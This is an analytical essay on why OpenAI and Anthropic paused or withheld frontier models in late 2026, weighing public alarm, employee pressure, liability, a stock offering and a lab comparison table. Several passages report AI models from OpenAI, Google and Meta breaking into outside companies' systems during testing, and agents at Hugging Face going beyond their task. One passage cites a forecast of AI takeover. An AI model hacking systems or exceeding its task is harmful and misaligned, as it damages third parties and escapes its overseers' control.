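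Anthropic's recent speed makes the delay look smaller still. METR estimated in November that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). At double speed, a lab that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it once made in 92 weeks.

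These figures measure only how long the delay postpones dangerous AI, and a delay can have other effects. Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve its security and alignment. If it uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, the delay could prevent a disaster without slowing AI at all. The estimate of two to three days does suggest that Anthropic lost less of its lead than "six weeks" implies.

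Outsiders can't easily check even whether the delay was real. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and was moving its computers to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if so, someone inside would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be harder to explain as part of the normal cycle. The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle this by reporting whether the next model was ready to train in November.

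### Why OpenAI and Anthropic held back

Public alarm came before both decisions, but many people inside the labs were worried before the public was. Amodei was already urging faster government action in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The employees' letter appeared six weeks before Coxon resigned. *Pacing consensus*, a blog post from September 6 (Sloan, 2026), quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace". Public alarm can't have caused this earlier worry, though it may have made the worry harder for managers to ignore.

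OpenAI's test results most directly explain why it shelved the model. The company named two weaknesses, which resemble what went wrong at Hugging Face, where agents went beyond their task. But a bad test result leads to a delay only if managers take it seriously, and OpenAI's managers hadn't always done so. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that they had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

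OpenAI's managers dismissed safety warnings before the break-ins and acted on them afterward, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison within one lab. The break-ins may have changed their minds directly, by proving the warnings right, or indirectly, by bringing bad publicity and lawsuits. The later warning may also have been stronger, since a failed evaluation is harder to dismiss than a colleague's prediction.

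Anthropic's delay is harder to explain because Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. If he is telling the truth, that seems to rule out a hidden accident at Anthropic. But in September he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of the two things that convinced him to slow down, and he thought every lab should act as if the attack had happened to it. So the incidents could have led to the delay by changing Anthropic's general policy.

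Many bosses signed the letter, so calling this a staff revolt would be misleading. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* lists Saachi Jain among the signatories. Two months later, Jain explained why OpenAI wouldn't release its new model. Employees' beliefs may therefore matter most when the worried employees make the decisions. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, which doesn't suggest that its managers were afraid of their staff.

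Recruitment may be a stronger source of pressure. Amodei says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but a lab could quickly notice that it was losing recruits, even without pressure from voters.

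Labs also had legal reasons to be careful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told them in September to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He meant this as a criticism, but it also supports the third premise because it implies that the threat of lawsuits was making labs more careful. The government had also shown that it could take a product off the market. According to Garekar, in June it used export control laws to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. This was three months before the extinction debate reached a mass audience.

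The new Congress is another possible reason for Anthropic's delay, which is due to end in January, about when the Democrats take control. One of StanislavKrym's commenters found the timing suspicious. A company that wanted to avoid new laws might make a show of restraint then. But in the same essay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing, a government power to block dangerous models, and a federal law that states could go beyond. He also opposed weakening companies' liability. A lab trying only to prevent regulation would be unlikely to ask for so much of it.

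The White House accord is a better example of a promise that could replace a law. The companies agreed to outside evaluators and board oversight, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

### The stock offering

Critics who suspect self-interest can cite plenty of evidence. Amodei published his first essay about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and he announced the delay 11 days after they began trading. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Karpf observed in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to put off going public.

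Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. A company that needs to build huge data centers has to raise money somewhere, and a public offering at least requires it to disclose more than private fundraising does.

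The timing also fits the marketing theory less well than it first appears. If Anthropic wanted the delay to impress investors, it should have announced the delay before the sale, when a higher price would have brought the company more cash. Anthropic may have feared that investors would dislike the news, in which case the delay was a real sacrifice and the 15.9% rise was a surprise. Or it may have decided too late to announce the delay before the sale, since Amodei said only that the company had decided recently.

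Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies routinely list every serious danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either fear marketing or sincerity.

Critics also doubt that outside evaluators can hold Anthropic to its commitments. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. About two months after Amodei called on everyone to slow down, METR did publish its finding that Anthropic was speeding up. This shows that METR can embarrass the company in front of its safety-minded supporters, but investors may have welcomed the finding. A finding that hurt Anthropic's sales would be a better test of METR's independence.

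In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes limit its choices in ways outsiders can't see. This assessment fits the record fairly well. He worries more that Anthropic's basic strategy speeds up the AI race.

### The labs that announced no delay

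AI models from Google and Meta also hacked other companies. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

| Lab | Model broke into a real system during tests | Senior person who backed pacing AI | Model held back for safety, September to early December 2026 |
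|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Chief executive | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | Yes | Chief executive | Pretraining of next model |
| Google | Yes | Head of Google DeepMind | None announced |
| Meta | Yes | Chief scientist | None announced |
| xAI | None reported | Musk | None announced |

All five labs signed the White House accord and faced the same president and the same frightened public. If general alarm were enough to make a lab hold back a model, Google, Meta or xAI would probably have done so too. They may have had no model that failed its tests, or may have delayed one quietly, but the difference between the labs suggests that alarm makes them act only when combined with something else.

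OpenAI and Anthropic have several things in common that could be that something else. Coxon accused both companies by name. Both also earn their money from AI models, whereas Google and Meta could lose customers' trust in their models and still sell advertising. And both have people in senior positions who think the danger is extreme. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in the week of Coxon's resignation. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November he thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause. His view hasn't been enough to make OpenAI pause.

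Chinese labs would be a useful comparison because American voters and juries have little power over them. None is known to have delayed a frontier model for safety in this period. That fits the idea that American pressure caused the American delays, but Chinese labs are also behind, and a lab trying to catch up has less reason to wait. RogerDearnaley, one of StanislavKrym's commenters, suggests that Chinese labs have fallen further behind because American labs have made it harder to train new models on the answers of American labs' best models. If so, caution became easier for American labs at about the same time as alarm rose, and some of the delays might have happened without the alarm.

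Better evidence should come in January, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. An extension would be hard to explain as marketing if Anthropic's shares were falling or a rival had just taken the lead. It would also be hard to explain as fear of Congress if the new majority had already moved on to other issues.
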